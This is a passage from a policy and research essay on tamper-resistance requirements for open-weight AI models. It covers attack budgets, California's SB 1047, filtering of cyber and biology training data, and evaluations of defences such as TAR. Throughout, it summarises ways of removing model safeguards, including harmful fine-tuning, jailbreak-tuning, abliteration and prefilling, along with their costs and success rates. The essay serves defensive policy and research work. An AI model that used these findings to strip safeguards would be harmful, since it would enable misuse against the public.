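| Data | Public data and examples written by models | Published research, cleaned by a specialist | New material from domain experts |
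| Kinds of attack | Any published tool | Any published method, alone or combined | Any method, including new ones |
| Counts as broken at | 45 | 55 | 65 |

The run counts show how much computation each tier allows. Nobody would repeat a short attack 19,300 times, and a professional team would spend the money on longer runs or reinforcement learning. The top budget of $500,000 would pay for training the small model from scratch more than eleven times, so testing it above about $43,000, the cost of training it once, would add little. This limit doesn't apply to the sparse model, because $500,000 is about 5 percent of its original training cost.

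A model in a higher tier should also pass the tests for the tiers below it. Suppose a model scores 70 percent with no safeguard, and with one, the best attack reaches 30 percent for $1,000, 50 percent for $50,000 and 68 percent for $1 million. The safeguard passes the first two tests, because 30 is below 45 and 50 is below 55, but fails the third. It stops amateurs and small groups from reaching the scores that concern the regulator, but a professional team can still get past the top threshold. A single pass or fail for the whole model would not show this difference.

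Scoring several budgets also reuses the worst-case evaluation that placed the model in a tier, since that evaluation gives the score at the highest budget. A developer could run both tests together if the testers record how much they spent to reach each score. If the score already includes an allowance for later attack methods, the budget shouldn't add another.

The largest jumps in the table are judgements that others could reasonably make differently. Someone who thinks terrorists rarely spend more than $10,000 on computing might lower the middle budget to that amount. Those worried about states would add a tier above $10 million, but a state that can spend that much has other ways of getting a model, and the second approach would probably make the extra tier pointless.

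### The number in California's vetoed bill

The closest legal precedent for a fine-tuning budget is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning would have taken on a developer's duties for the new model.

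Below the cut-off, the original developer kept those duties. It had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Its safety plan had to explain how tests accounted for changes made after training, which expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

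The cut-off would have worked as an attack budget in one sense, because the original developer would not have been responsible for tampering beyond it. At $3 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $62.5 million, and they are about 2.4 million times the computation used to attack the small model. The bill required reasonable care, not proof that a safeguard would survive that much tampering, which no developer could have given. Courts and officials would have had to decide how much tampering a developer should have expected.

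The drafters probably chose the figure to separate new developers from ordinary customers, so a regulator shouldn't copy it as a test of safeguards. The bill also treated cheap fine-tuning oddly. Its definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $200. A copy with its safeguards removed by a method other than fine-tuning would still have counted, whatever the cost. A California Assembly committee analysis gives the fine-tuning cut-off for new developers without any cost condition, which suggests that the drafters added the condition later and may not have adjusted every definition to fit it.

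Other parts of the bill are more useful as templates. It would have let a state agency replace the compute figures starting in 2027 and adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation, so updating them wouldn't have required a new law. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which puts the second approach to setting a budget into legal form. The exclusion covered only information available from sources "other than a covered model" or its derivatives, so a developer couldn't have used one dangerous release to excuse the next.

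JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* called the bill's fine-tuning provision unique. The provision never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. These objections concern the choice of trigger more than the fine-tuning cut-off, and a rule that used capability tests would partly address them.

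### One break can serve everyone

The most serious objection to matching budgets to attackers is that attackers can share their work. If a safeguard costs $50,000 to remove, it protects against no one once a single person has paid that and released the modified model. The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show that people readily do this for others.

The taxonomy's other example attacker is a graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and can run a model but not alter one. Almost any safeguard would be enough if the researcher had to rely on their own resources, but they only need to find a copy that somebody else has altered, perhaps for an unrelated reason such as disliking refusals.

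A regulator should therefore base the budget on the most capable attacker who is likely to share the modified model. A state or terrorist cell that broke a safeguard would have good reason to keep the model to itself, since publishing it would attract attention and help rivals. Hobbyists publish for status or on principle, and criminals can sell access. For example, 1,000 customers paying $50 each would cover the middle budget in the table. On this view, the lowest tier's $1,000 is too little for any model that would attract many users once its safeguards were removed, and the regulator should probably move such models up a tier.

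Sharing also lets many people combine small efforts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, one person making ten attempts would almost certainly fail, but if a thousand people made one attempt each, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. They could also publish partial results, so that each attacker started where the last one stopped. The number of attempts in a test should therefore reflect the whole community around a popular model, and testers should be able to build on one another's work.

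The budget is still useful despite this objection. Attackers have to break the safeguard on every new model, and making this harder reduces the number of people who can do it and may delay the first public copy without the safeguard. Even a few months could give software companies time to fix flaws or laboratories time to improve screening. But the budget mostly buys time, and a regulator shouldn't count on the safeguard holding for as long as people use the model.

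### Falling costs and the lack of an agreed level

The price of an attack falls as chips improve and training methods become more efficient. Suppose that each year the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 and better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of 3. The cost of an attack then falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, or about 74 over three years. A regulator that wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 in computation three years after release would need it to cost about $740,000 on the release date. If only the hardware improves, the figure is about $27,000.

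The rate for fine-tuning is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from training new models, and fine-tuning against a safeguard may not improve as quickly. Labour and data were the largest costs of the attack on the small model, and they don't fall with chip prices. But if AI agents take over most of the engineering, those costs could fall faster than chip prices.

A budget in dollars adjusts automatically for models released later, since the same $50,000 buys more computation each year, but not for models that are already public. For those, the regulator has to multiply the budget to cover the expected fall in costs over a chosen period, such as two or three years. At the faster rate, the middle tier's $25,000 of computation would become about $1.9 million, more than the entire top-tier budget. Applying the full multiplier to every tier would require protection that no known safeguard has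 been shown to provide. The regulator might reasonably start with the hardware rate, which gives about $69,000, and publish its reasons.

There is also no agreed level to start from. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard procedure for tampering tests, and that researchers measure attacks variously in tokens, steps, computation or effort. Ordinary refusal training would fail even the $1,000 test, and Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier at all.

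Any budget chosen now will be partly arbitrary, but the alternative is to let each developer choose its own. Regulators could reduce the damage from a bad first choice by having developers report the best score attackers reached at several levels of spending, such as $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, instead of a single pass or fail. They could then compare safeguards and change the budget later without repeating every test. The results would be comparable only if developers used the same prices and counted labour in the same way.

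Passing the test would still be limited evidence of safety. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher quoted in the taxonomy, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A safeguard that withstands a $50,000 attack budget has survived only the attacks that one group of testers thought of. The regulator can make the test more informative by paying outsiders to attack the model with the same budget and rewarding anyone who breaks the safeguard for less.

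## Applying the requirement to one hazard or to the whole model

A model can cross the threshold for cyberattack while staying well below the one for biological weapons, so a rule has to specify which hazards the developer must address. Under domain scope, the developer has to show tamper resistance only in the domain where the model crossed the threshold. Under whole-model scope, crossing any one threshold means the developer has to show that the model resists harmful retraining of every kind.

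Abilities develop unevenly. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released with open weights in June 2026, it found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That two-month lead is small, but it could put a model over a fixed threshold in one domain but not in the others.

### What whole-model scope would require

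Applying the requirement to the whole model by repeating the tampering test in every listed hazard domain adds very little. Suppose the requirement begins at a score of 45, and under worst-case elicitation a model scores 62 in cyberattack and 40 in biology. A safeguard fails if an attacker raises the score to 45. Testers with at least as many resources as that attacker reached only 40 in biology, so the model passes the biology test without any safeguard.

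A rule could instead require developers to make the model resist all fine-tuning. That would prevent a hospital from fine-tuning the model to write better discharge letters, and it would remove much of the reason for publishing weights.

The remaining version would require the model to keep refusing harmful requests in general after an attacker had spent the set budget trying to change that. The requests would include fraud, harassment and propaganda, which no capability threshold covers. From here on, "whole-model scope" refers to this version.

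### Protecting only the domain that crossed

Applying the requirement to one hazard puts the burden where somebody has measured a danger and leaves ordinary customisation mostly unaffected. For example, a safeguard that makes a model slow to learn how to attack software shouldn't affect a company that fine-tunes it to translate contracts. Protecting all of a model's refusals is harder because, as Dombrowski and colleagues found, ordinary fine-tuning can destroy them by accident. A safeguard against such accidental loss would have to either survive nearly every kind of customisation or block it.

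The evidence on data filtering also favours applying the requirement to one domain. Casper and colleagues reviewed the experiments and concluded that removing data about entire fields of science or engineering can make a model's safeguards more durable. Removing data about niche scientific topics does not seem to do this, and neither does filtering against a simple tendency, such as toxicity or answering harmful requests. They caution that precise comparisons are hard because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

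A likely explanation is how much an attacker has to teach the model. To restore a missing field, the attacker must supply its vocabulary, methods and results. To restore one missing topic, a few documents may be enough, because the model already understands the surrounding material. Changing an attitude takes even less, and ten hostile examples were enough to do it in one commercial model. Applying the requirement to the whole model would therefore require an attitude to resist tampering, which is where filtering has helped least.

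The same finding is a reason not to define the domains too narrowly. If a regulator defined a hazard as a single pathogen, developers would respond with narrow filters, which don't last. But a filter broad enough to last also removes more useful knowledge.

### Protecting the whole model

A developer who protects only against cyberattack does nothing about harms that no domain covers, such as phishing. The models that Alice stripped of their safety training answered requests about phishing as well as weapons. But skill at hacking is an odd trigger for a duty about phishing, because a model that is poor at hacking and good at writing scam messages would escape the duty whether it applied to one hazard or to the whole model. As with abuse imagery, a separate rule that applies at any level of capability would address these harms more directly.

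Dangerous capabilities also tend to emerge together. According to The Next Web, the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found that it trailed two closed American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in both. A developer whose model crosses the cyber threshold should expect its next model to cross the biology threshold. Because training data has to be filtered before pre-training, filtering for both hazards at once costs less than training twice. This is a good reason for a developer to do more than the rule requires, but a weaker reason for the rule to require it, because a regulator can test biology capabilities directly instead of inferring them from cyber capabilities.

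SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (ones with both legitimate and harmful applications). Refusals therefore did not lower its scores, which makes them closer to a worst case than a more guarded model's first test scores would be, though further training in either domain might still raise them. Under whole-model scope, Z.AI would have had to train refusals into the model and then make them durable, and nobody knows how to do the second.

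The most serious argument for a wider scope is that a model may rebuild dangerous knowledge that its developer removed. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) calls it a critical challenge to prevent harmful abilities from emerging through combinations of knowledge. A capable model might work out a filtered subject from general knowledge, much as someone who understands locks can often open one without a guide to it. The paper adds that removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms, presumably because a model that doesn't recognise a danger can't avoid it.

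Making refusals durable wouldn't solve this. An attacker who removes them can use the same reasoning ability, and one who fails to may still get help by splitting a task into harmless-looking questions. The objection does justify a demanding test. The duty should concern how well the model performs in the domain after tampering, with any documents and tools the budget allows, rather than whether the developer deleted a certain set of files. If the model can reason its way back to the missing knowledge, it will score higher on the test, and the developer will have to remove more.

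### Biology

Biology is hard to learn largely because it can't be deduced. Someone had to run an experiment to find out which conditions keep a given cell culture alive. Thinking Machines argues that a meaningful share of biological knowledge consists of specific findings like this (protocols, conditions, reagents and results), which a model acquires from particular documents. A developer can leave those documents out of the training data and keep the rest.

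The company calls this a hypothesis and accepts that a capable model might use general reasoning to re-derive what was missing. Early results are encouraging, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering can be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training.

Filtering takes little computation. One multi-stage filter that Casper and colleagues describe needed less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model. The larger drawback is that it also removed many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker need overlapping knowledge, so a filter broad enough to give lasting protection will make the model less useful to the researcher. A filter that removes too little may achieve nothing, as seems to have happened when OpenAI cut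 some of the biology data for gpt-oss.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them effectively when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. The attacker then has to find the right document and recognise it. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that models with expert knowledge likewise search better than models without it, but they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering removes some of the judgement a novice would most want from the model, even when the documents are public.

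### Cyberattack

An attacker looking for a flaw in a program reads the code, finds the programmer's mistake, writes something that triggers it, looks at the error message and tries again. Developers train models to do all of this for ordinary programmers. OpenAI writes that defensive and offensive cyber work often draw on the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point about finding vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit and defenders patch. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely intertwined.

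OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests that much of a model's hacking skill is general, since practice on hacking challenges barely helped the model and most of its failures had little to do with security. A model that managed its tools and time better would probably become a better hacker without any training on hacking. Specialised training must add something, however. Axios reports that Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, which would have been a waste of money if good programming ability were enough. Leaving attack data out of training would probably remove the skill that specialised training adds but leave most of the general skill.

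Attackers could also put the layer back more easily in cyber than in biology. A computer can check whether an attack on a test program worked, so someone with the weights could let the model make thousands of attempts and train it on the successes. Checking a laboratory protocol takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks. Security researchers also publish detailed accounts of the flaws they find to help defenders. The same attack budget should therefore recover more ability in cyber than in biology. Testing both kinds of filter with the same budget would measure the difference.

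### The reduced-cyber releases

Chinese developers began filtering for cyber risks in autumn 2026. Ding and Anderson connect this to an October draft from China's Ministry of Commerce that would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Moonshot limited the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, and Tencent and Alibaba followed in November.

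Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out training material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). It kept material on finding and fixing flaws. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* reports that internal teams found no significant concerns about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks "in the tested areas". They also found that Hy4 knew a good deal of biology but was worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments.

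The filtering doesn't seem to have held back the model's commercial abilities. Tencent (2026) presents Hy4 as one of the leading open-source models. In the company's blind comparison, 213 finance professionals scored models on 579 tasks, and Hy4 averaged 3.04, ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 2.97. Tencent also reports a 19.1 percent gain over the earlier Hy4 Preview on a game development benchmark. But the two versions differ in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the filter's effect. To measure that, Tencent would need to compare Hy4 with a model trained the same way but with the attack data left in.

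The loss of usefulness would probably show up in security work, which finance and game tests don't measure. After the July break-in, Hugging Face needed an open model for reverse engineering. A model that never learned reverse engineering might comply with such a request and still not be much use.

Alibaba introduced Qwen4-Max on 16 November. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company removed data for offensive tasks, kept data for detecting and fixing vulnerabilities, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba's in-house experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* reports a higher score for writing secure code and notes that nobody outside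 the company has verified the safety results.

Alibaba says Qwen4-Max is also very good at programming. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) says that it scored near the top of coding benchmarks, above Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This could mean that a developer can remove attack skill and keep the rest, or equally that a little fine-tuning would make the model a strong attacker. Only a tampering test would show which, and attackers can't run one because Alibaba kept the weights private, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

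Published accounts of Hy4 and Qwen4-Max describe no attempt to train the attack skills back in. That is the important test for Hy4, because Tencent planned to publish its weights within days of the launch. An attacker could also start from the older open-weight version that Tencent released in August, because Tencent built its training data partly around the work of the company's own security experts, according to *Hy4 Preview*, the model's page. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect", and that no current method eliminates the risk.

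### Withholding part of a model

Filtering takes an ability away from everyone, including defenders. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, tests a way to store the ability separately. Before training starts, the method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the main network learns from them only some of the time. On general text, the main network always learns, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the network gets used to running with and without one. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned about virology.

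The method builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which uses biology as an example of the problem because ordinary biological knowledge includes much of what someone would need to build a weapon. The paper also found that a module trained on some of the data about a subject tends to learn related, unlabelled knowledge too, which could make up for a filter's mistakes. When Roland and colleagues labelled only part of the sensitive data, their method removed the subject far better than filtering did.

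The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and the resulting model resisted retraining better than one that had unlearned the subject after training. One training run produced five versions of the model at a fifth of the cost of five runs on filtered data. The difference between a model with a subject and one without it grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters.

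An open-weight developer could use this method to publish the main network and keep the cyber module on its own servers for vetted defenders. This would only make sense if the rule covered a single domain, because there is no module for willingness to do harm. If the module leaked, though, anyone who had it could restore the cyber ability to any public copy. The download would be small, since each module had about 6 percent as many parameters as the model.

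The evidence is still limited. The retraining attack used about half a million tokens, which a single H100 could process in about six seconds at the speed assumed for the budgets above, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability even from filtered models. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into systems. The overlap problem may also apply. In a preliminary test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65 percent of the way through its training. Stories on different topics share most of their language, and attack code may share as much with other code.

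### A model above the line in cyber only

Under the illustrative tiers from the discussion of budgets, the model that scores 62 in cyberattack and 40 in biology falls in the middle tier for cyberattack, so its cyber score must stay below 45 after a $1,000 attack and below 55 after a $50,000 one. Under whole-model scope, the regulator might also require the model to refuse at least 80 percent of harmful requests after a $1,000 attack. The developer trains the model again without offensive security data. All the figures are invented, and the scores include the margin for later attacks.

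| Measurement | Original | Retrained without attack data | Domain scope | Whole-model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber score after a $1,000 attack | 52 | 41 | Below 45 | Below 45 |
| Cyber score after a $50,000 attack | 62 | 53 | Below 55 | Below 55 |
| Biology score after a $50,000 attack | 40 | 40 | Below 45 | Below 45 |
| Harmful requests refused after a $1,000 attack | 3% | 3% | No requirement | At least 80% |
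| Ordinary programming test | 70% | 67% | No requirement | No requirement |

Under domain scope, the retrained model passes. The developer has paid for a second training run, and the model scores three points lower in programming. Testers have to measure biology again, because Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering one domain has unintended effects on another. A hospital can fine-tune the published model freely, but so can a scammer, who can remove its refusals within minutes and use it to write convincing phishing messages, much like the thousands of models already available with their refusals removed.

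If the requirement applies to the whole model, the same model fails by 77 points on refusals, and the developer has no known way to close the gap, so in practice it must keep the weights private. The public avoids one more source of phishing messages but loses an open model that met the standard for the hazard that triggered the requirement. With current techniques, whole-model scope works as a ban on publishing any model that crosses a capability threshold in any domain. Anyone who wants that ban should propose it openly, with its own threshold.

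In cyber, applying the requirement to a single domain can be nearly as restrictive as applying it to the whole model. Suppose the $50,000 attackers train the filtered model on published accounts of software flaws and reach a cyber score of 57, not 53. The developer could widen the filter to cover debugging and the low-level programming that exploits depend on. If that brought the cyber score down to 54 but cut the programming score from 67 to 50 percent, most customers would go elsewhere. The developer might preserve some of the value with a module, releasing the weakened main network publicly and offering full programming ability through a hosted service. In biology, the same developer could probably have filtered out the weapons-related literature and kept nearly all of its customers.

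## Testing whether safeguards survive the budget

The illustrative tiers require a safeguard to withstand attacks that cost $1,000, $50,000 or $1 million. If developers can build such safeguards, the rule rewards them for doing so, but if they can't, it amounts to the ban discussed earlier. The main published tests suggest that safeguards added to a finished model fail against attacks within even the lowest budget. Leaving hazardous text out of the training data works better, but the longest attack in the main experiment on that approach would have cost about $26.

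### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a way of training a finished model to resist fine-tuning. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats this cycle:

1. Run a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model. The simulated attacks had 64 steps.
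2. Measure how much of the dangerous ability came back.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Train on ordinary text at the same time, keeping the model's activations on that text close to their starting values so that it stays useful.

The measurement in step 2 makes a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about each next word kept the error high throughout the attack.

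Llama 3 8B went through 750 cycles of TAR training, followed by 28 attacks that varied the data, training algorithm, learning rate and batch size. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. On the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where guessing scores 25 percent, the undefended model scored 70.5 percent. The TAR model scored 24.0 percent before the attacks and averaged 31.3 percent after them, while models with four other safeguards averaged 57 to 60 percent after the same attacks. TAR did less to protect refusals. Attacks on them succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training.

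TAR also cut the model's score on general knowledge questions from 67.3 to 54.9 percent. It failed against two of the 28 attacks, which used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. The average obscures these failures, because if 26 attacks produced models that scored 28 percent and two produced models that scored 70, the average would still be 31, but an attacker would keep one of the two models that scored 70.

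### Claimed and confirmed durability

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., December 2024) presents several case studies of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning and warns against relying on them too heavily. Kuo and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple variations of the fine-tuning attack defeat TAR. A likely reason is that training against simulated attacks mostly builds resistance to similar attacks. A different learning rate or training algorithm changes the weights along another path, which the defence may never have been trained against.

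The preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed in its abstract that attackers couldn't remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the conference version's abstract reduced this to hundreds.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps. Because one step can process many examples, the gap may be smaller than it looks. Standard safety training and unlearning are undone within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

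### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training and unlearning try to suppress what a model already knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to keep that knowledge out of the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full dataset or a version with text about dual-use biology filtered out.

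The filter had two stages. The first searched all the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. It passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92 percent of them. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents screened the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in the final phase.

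The classifier used 0.83 percent as many operations as training the model, but the whole filtering run took up roughly 18 percent as much chip time. Filtering occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour, while training took about 15,800 chip-hours by the formula used earlier. The chips were probably idle for much of the word search, which ran on ordinary processors. Filtering's share would be far smaller for a frontier model, because a developer has to filter a dataset only once, however large the model.

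O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training, and filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and in earlier tests had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

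These were fairly weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached about 50 percent on the biology benchmark, and they didn't turn any of them into chatbots or agents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need more extensive filtering. A filter that misses one document in a hundred might be enough for a small model but not for a frontier one.

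In the same experiment, as mentioned earlier, filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Presumably the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the documents provided the information that filtering had removed.

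### Nine attacks on 21 models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of refusal safeguards. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine used harmless training data to imitate accidental damage. Software tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack.

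Researchers scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its previous score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the most successful attack on one Qwen model would have been one that cut its knowledge score from 59 to 18 percent. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but probably couldn't help much with them.

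Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most harmful attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples combined with jailbreak-style prompts. Among the defended models, TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But TAR cut the model's knowledge score from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack, although about 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

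The original developers had produced those five defended models, so Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On the two models with instruction training, four of the seven defences had scores within 0.04 of the undefended score, averaged over the malicious attacks. Two others left the Llama models with almost no general knowledge, and the attacks still produced scores of at least 0.70.

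The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect a company whose own data contains a few bad examples, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, because scores rose to at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

Bigger models were no harder to alter. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83.

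These scores measure whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct. Hossain and colleagues also didn't test data filtering, so their results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and similar defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model to add a harmful ability. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues pointed out that most models already have a good deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to remove the refusals. They tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, using two attacks that require no training. These were abliteration and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply.

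Abliteration was far more effective. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each of three sets that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after abliteration.

| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM barely helped. TAR looks better, but the TAR model scored 47.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0 percent for the original model. The TAR model also answered 29 percent of the HarmBench requests without being attacked.

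The attack success rates are somewhat generous to the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. But ten variants, chosen in advance on separate requests, achieved on average 85 percent of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for TAR, giving 33 percent in their main HarmBench results but 77 percent in their breakdown by number of variants, for what they describe as the same full search.

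Adding simulated abliteration to training with TAR reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 67 percent and of fine-tuning from 77 to 43 percent. This is an improvement, but a model that answers 43 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning hasn't kept a useful safeguard.

Testing only against fine-tuning would miss attacks that leave a model's weights unchanged. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, people who run a model themselves may be able to manipulate its prompts or activations instead, with far fewer resources. These attacks should have little effect on a model whose dangerous training data was well filtered, because removing its refusals can't give it knowledge it never learned.

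### Why removing information doesn't certify resistance

Proof that the hazardous information is gone isn't enough for a regulator to skip attack tests, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026).

They define a model's recovery time as the number of fine-tuning updates an attacker needs to bring its error on the harmful task down to a set level. A certificate takes some measurement of the released model and turns it into a guaranteed minimum recovery time. If γ(θ) is the measurement for a model with weights θ, and τ(θ) is the shortest recovery time for any attack in a stated family, then B is a certificate if:

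B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ)

This has to hold for every model in the class the certificate covers. A certificate that guarantees only that an attack needs at least one update is useless, since this is true of any model that doesn't already meet the target.

They studied mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. It is zero if, for example, you can learn nothing about the right answer to a harmful question from a model's output.

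Their counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. Its input X is either +1 or −1, and its output is a × X. The harmful task is to output X. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about X. The model's error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1 and reduces the error to zero. A certificate based on information alone therefore cannot guarantee that an attack needs more than one update, even when the information is zero.

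In a second model, with output a × b × X, two versions contain the same information about the task but are at opposite extremes in how well they resist fine-tuning. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, but one update restores the harmful ability. With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but the slope is zero for both weights, so this kind of fine-tuning never changes them.

General knowledge can have a similar effect in real models, making a missing topic quick to relearn.

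Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on biology questions for 293 updates, with three runs each. They also tested versions with some weights rescaled so that the changes cancelled out. Rescaling takes one pass through those weights and doesn't change the model's answers, but it affects how quickly fine-tuning works.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Updates to reach 60% in training (median) |
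|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

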